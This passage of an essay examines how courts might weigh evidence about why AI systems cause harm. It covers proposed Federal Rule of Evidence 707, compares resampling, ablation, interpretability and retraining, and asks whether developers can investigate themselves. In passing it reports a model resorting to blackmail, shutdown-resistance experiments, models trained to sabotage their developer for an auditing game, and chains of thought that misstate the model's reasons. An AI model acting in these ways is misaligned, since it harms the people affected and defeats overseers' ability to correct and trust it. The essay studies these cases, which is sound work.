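*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft. The party would have to meet the same four requirements, ordinarily by calling an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would have to give the other side notice. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether others can reproduce or audit the output and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. The rule could cover an AI auditor's conclusion about why the pharmacy chatbot gave its advice, but it probably wouldn't cover the advice itself if the customer offered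 it only to prove what the chatbot told her.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. A year later the committee revised the draft but declined to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

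### Seven kinds of evidence compared

No American court appears to have decided whether an expert may use resampling, interpretability, data attribution or retraining to explain a language model's harmful output, so the last column is mostly a prediction based on Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Main error | Cost | Who can repeat it | Likely standing in a US court (analysis) |
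|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident-investigation narrative | Which conditions came together, and who controlled them? | It ends at the kind of cause the investigator's method looks for | Months of staff time | Anyone with the records | Good for the sequence of events, weaker for naming one root cause |
| Rollback or prompt ablation | Did this change make a difference? | Several changes happen at once, or a second cause hides the effect | Hours or days | The company, or outsiders if both versions remain available | Good if the company discloses its runs and rates |
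| Resampling | What would have changed this action? | The edited record looks artificial | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Anyone with the exact model and the full record | Good if conditions closely match the event |
| The model's own explanation | What might the reason have been? | The explanation may not reflect the process behind the action | Almost nothing | Anyone with the log can read it, but asking again takes the model | Good proof of what the model wrote, poor proof of why it acted |
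| Interpretability | Which internal features can produce the behaviour? | The feature isn't what normally produces it, or has a misleading label | Days or weeks of specialist work | Anyone with the weights | Weak alone, useful as support |
| Data attribution | Which training examples contributed most? | It misses a cause spread over many documents | Up to several training runs' worth of computing | Anyone with the weights and training data, usually only the developer | Weak for large models |
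| Counterfactual retraining | Would a differently trained model behave this way? | Too few runs, or a small model standing in for a large one | At least one training run for each version | Usually only the developer | Good for what a kind of training can do, weaker for a single harm |

Some existing rules bear on the last column. The law that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits doesn't generally exclude its investigators' factual reports. The Tesla case shows that a judge may let an expert testify about a malfunction the expert can't fully explain.

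Under Rule 407, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after the harm, such as a rollback, to prove negligence or a defect. A court may admit the repair for another purpose, for example to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. Many courts don't apply the exclusion to a company's tests and analyses. If someone sued xAI over the Grok posts, a judge might exclude evidence that xAI deleted the three lines but admit the ablation results.

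Furman writes that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A chain of thought offered as a model's own explanation might therefore be easier to admit than a human witness's diary, without being any more reliable.

Ablation, resampling and retraining provide the strongest scientific evidence because each changes a suspected cause and measures the effect. Narratives and the model's own explanations are more useful for deciding which suspected cause to change. Interpretability findings can also be strong evidence, but only when the investigator intervenes on a feature and the argument doesn't depend on the feature's label. Data attribution ranks lowest for now because the methods that need less computation are so unreliable on language models.

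### Agreement and conflict between methods

The most convincing agreement is between Anthropic's and AISI's experiments on Mythos 5. The two teams edited records of different incidents, and each could have got a different result, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two experts who read the same log in the same way.

Methods conflicted most sharply when resampling undermined the explanation Anthropic had drawn from Mythos 5's chain of thought. When two experiments conflict, as Palisade Research's and Google DeepMind's did over shutdown, researchers can try one group's prompts in the other's environment, but they have no such test when they disagree about what a log means.

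In several cases, the findings depended on what investigators could access. The Tesla plaintiffs relied on crash data that a hacker had recovered. Grosse and colleagues' search of training data led to science fiction only for the larger of two models. METR could check OpenAI's account of its agents' goals, but not its account of their training.

Differences of purpose, such as the one between the NTSB and the prosecutors in the Uber case, are less worrying. When investigators disagree, it helps to ask first whether each wants to prevent harm, punish it or compensate for it. If they have the same purpose and still disagree, one of them is probably missing evidence.

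### Whether a court needs a mechanism

Courts have often accepted that one thing causes another before anyone knew how. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer decades before researchers understood in detail how smoke damages the relevant genes. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who co-wrote one of those studies, argued in 1965 that a biologically plausible mechanism helps but can't be required, because what seems plausible depends on the knowledge of the day.

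In the Bendectin litigation, statistical evidence outweighed evidence resembling a mechanism. The plaintiffs' experts relied on the drug's chemical structure, experiments on animals and cells, and their own reanalysis of earlier data. But more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients had not found that the drug caused birth defects, and the appeals court excluded the experts' testimony. A lawyer who could show a jury a "toxic persona" feature, but no rise in harmful replies, would be in much the same position.

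The case for demanding a mechanism is strongest when the evidence comes from a different system from the one that caused the harm. Epidemiologists can usually assume that one human body works much like another, but fine-tuning on insecure code affected GPT-4o and weaker models very differently. An expert who applies a result from one model to another therefore needs some reason to think the two work alike. A mechanism can also help in cases like the merged fires, where removing either cause alone would not change the outcome.

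Under the draft note to Rule 707, if nobody can explain how an AI system produced output offered as evidence, the judge should in most cases find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies. The same rule is sensible for causal claims about AI systems. An expert who has rerun the same model on the same conversation, with and without the suspected cause, needs a mechanism less than most epidemiologists do, because the comparison is free of confounding. If the expert has only a different model to test, they need a mechanism, or results from several models, to show that the finding applies to the model involved in the harm.

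### Whether developers can investigate themselves

The main argument for letting developers investigate is that they have the weights, the training data, the old checkpoints and the computing power. Some developers have also published findings unfavorable to them, as Anthropic did when it shifted the blame from its test set-up to its model.

However, a developer chooses what to test and what to publish, and it gains more from some answers than from others. xAI described the cause of the Grok posts as independent of its model, which was convenient for a company about to launch a new one. Anthropic traced the blackmail to science fiction, which other people wrote. Both companies may have been honest, but an investigator who finds a welcome explanation early may stop looking, and outsiders can't tell whether that happened unless they see the experiments that failed.

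Under American evidence law, a plaintiff can usually use a company's published statements against it, but the company can't ordinarily offer them as proof that they are true. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railroad use its engineer's statement about a crossing accident as a routine business record, because the statement's main use was in litigation. The appeals court that excluded the Bendectin experts gave weight to whether an expert's research had begun independently of the lawsuit. That test would favour AISI's work on Mythos 5 over an internal study that a company began after a family sued. The company's lawyers might also be able to keep such a study confidential if its findings were unfavourable.

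Outside investigators have conflicts of interest too. METR depended on OpenAI for access, and a plaintiff's expert works for the plaintiff. In Anthropic's auditing game, the one team without access to the training data failed, which suggests that independence can't replace access.

It would be better for outsiders to choose the experiments and the developer to run them. The outsiders would write down the rival explanations, the edits and the number of runs in advance, and the developer would have to release every result. They could also test the investigators by including some models with planted faults and some without, and not revealing which were which. Anthropic has tried part of this in a blind game with three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company. In a lawsuit, Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, who could design reruns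 for the company to carry out on its own machines under a confidentiality order. Judges seldom use this power, but it suits disputes in which only one side has the model.
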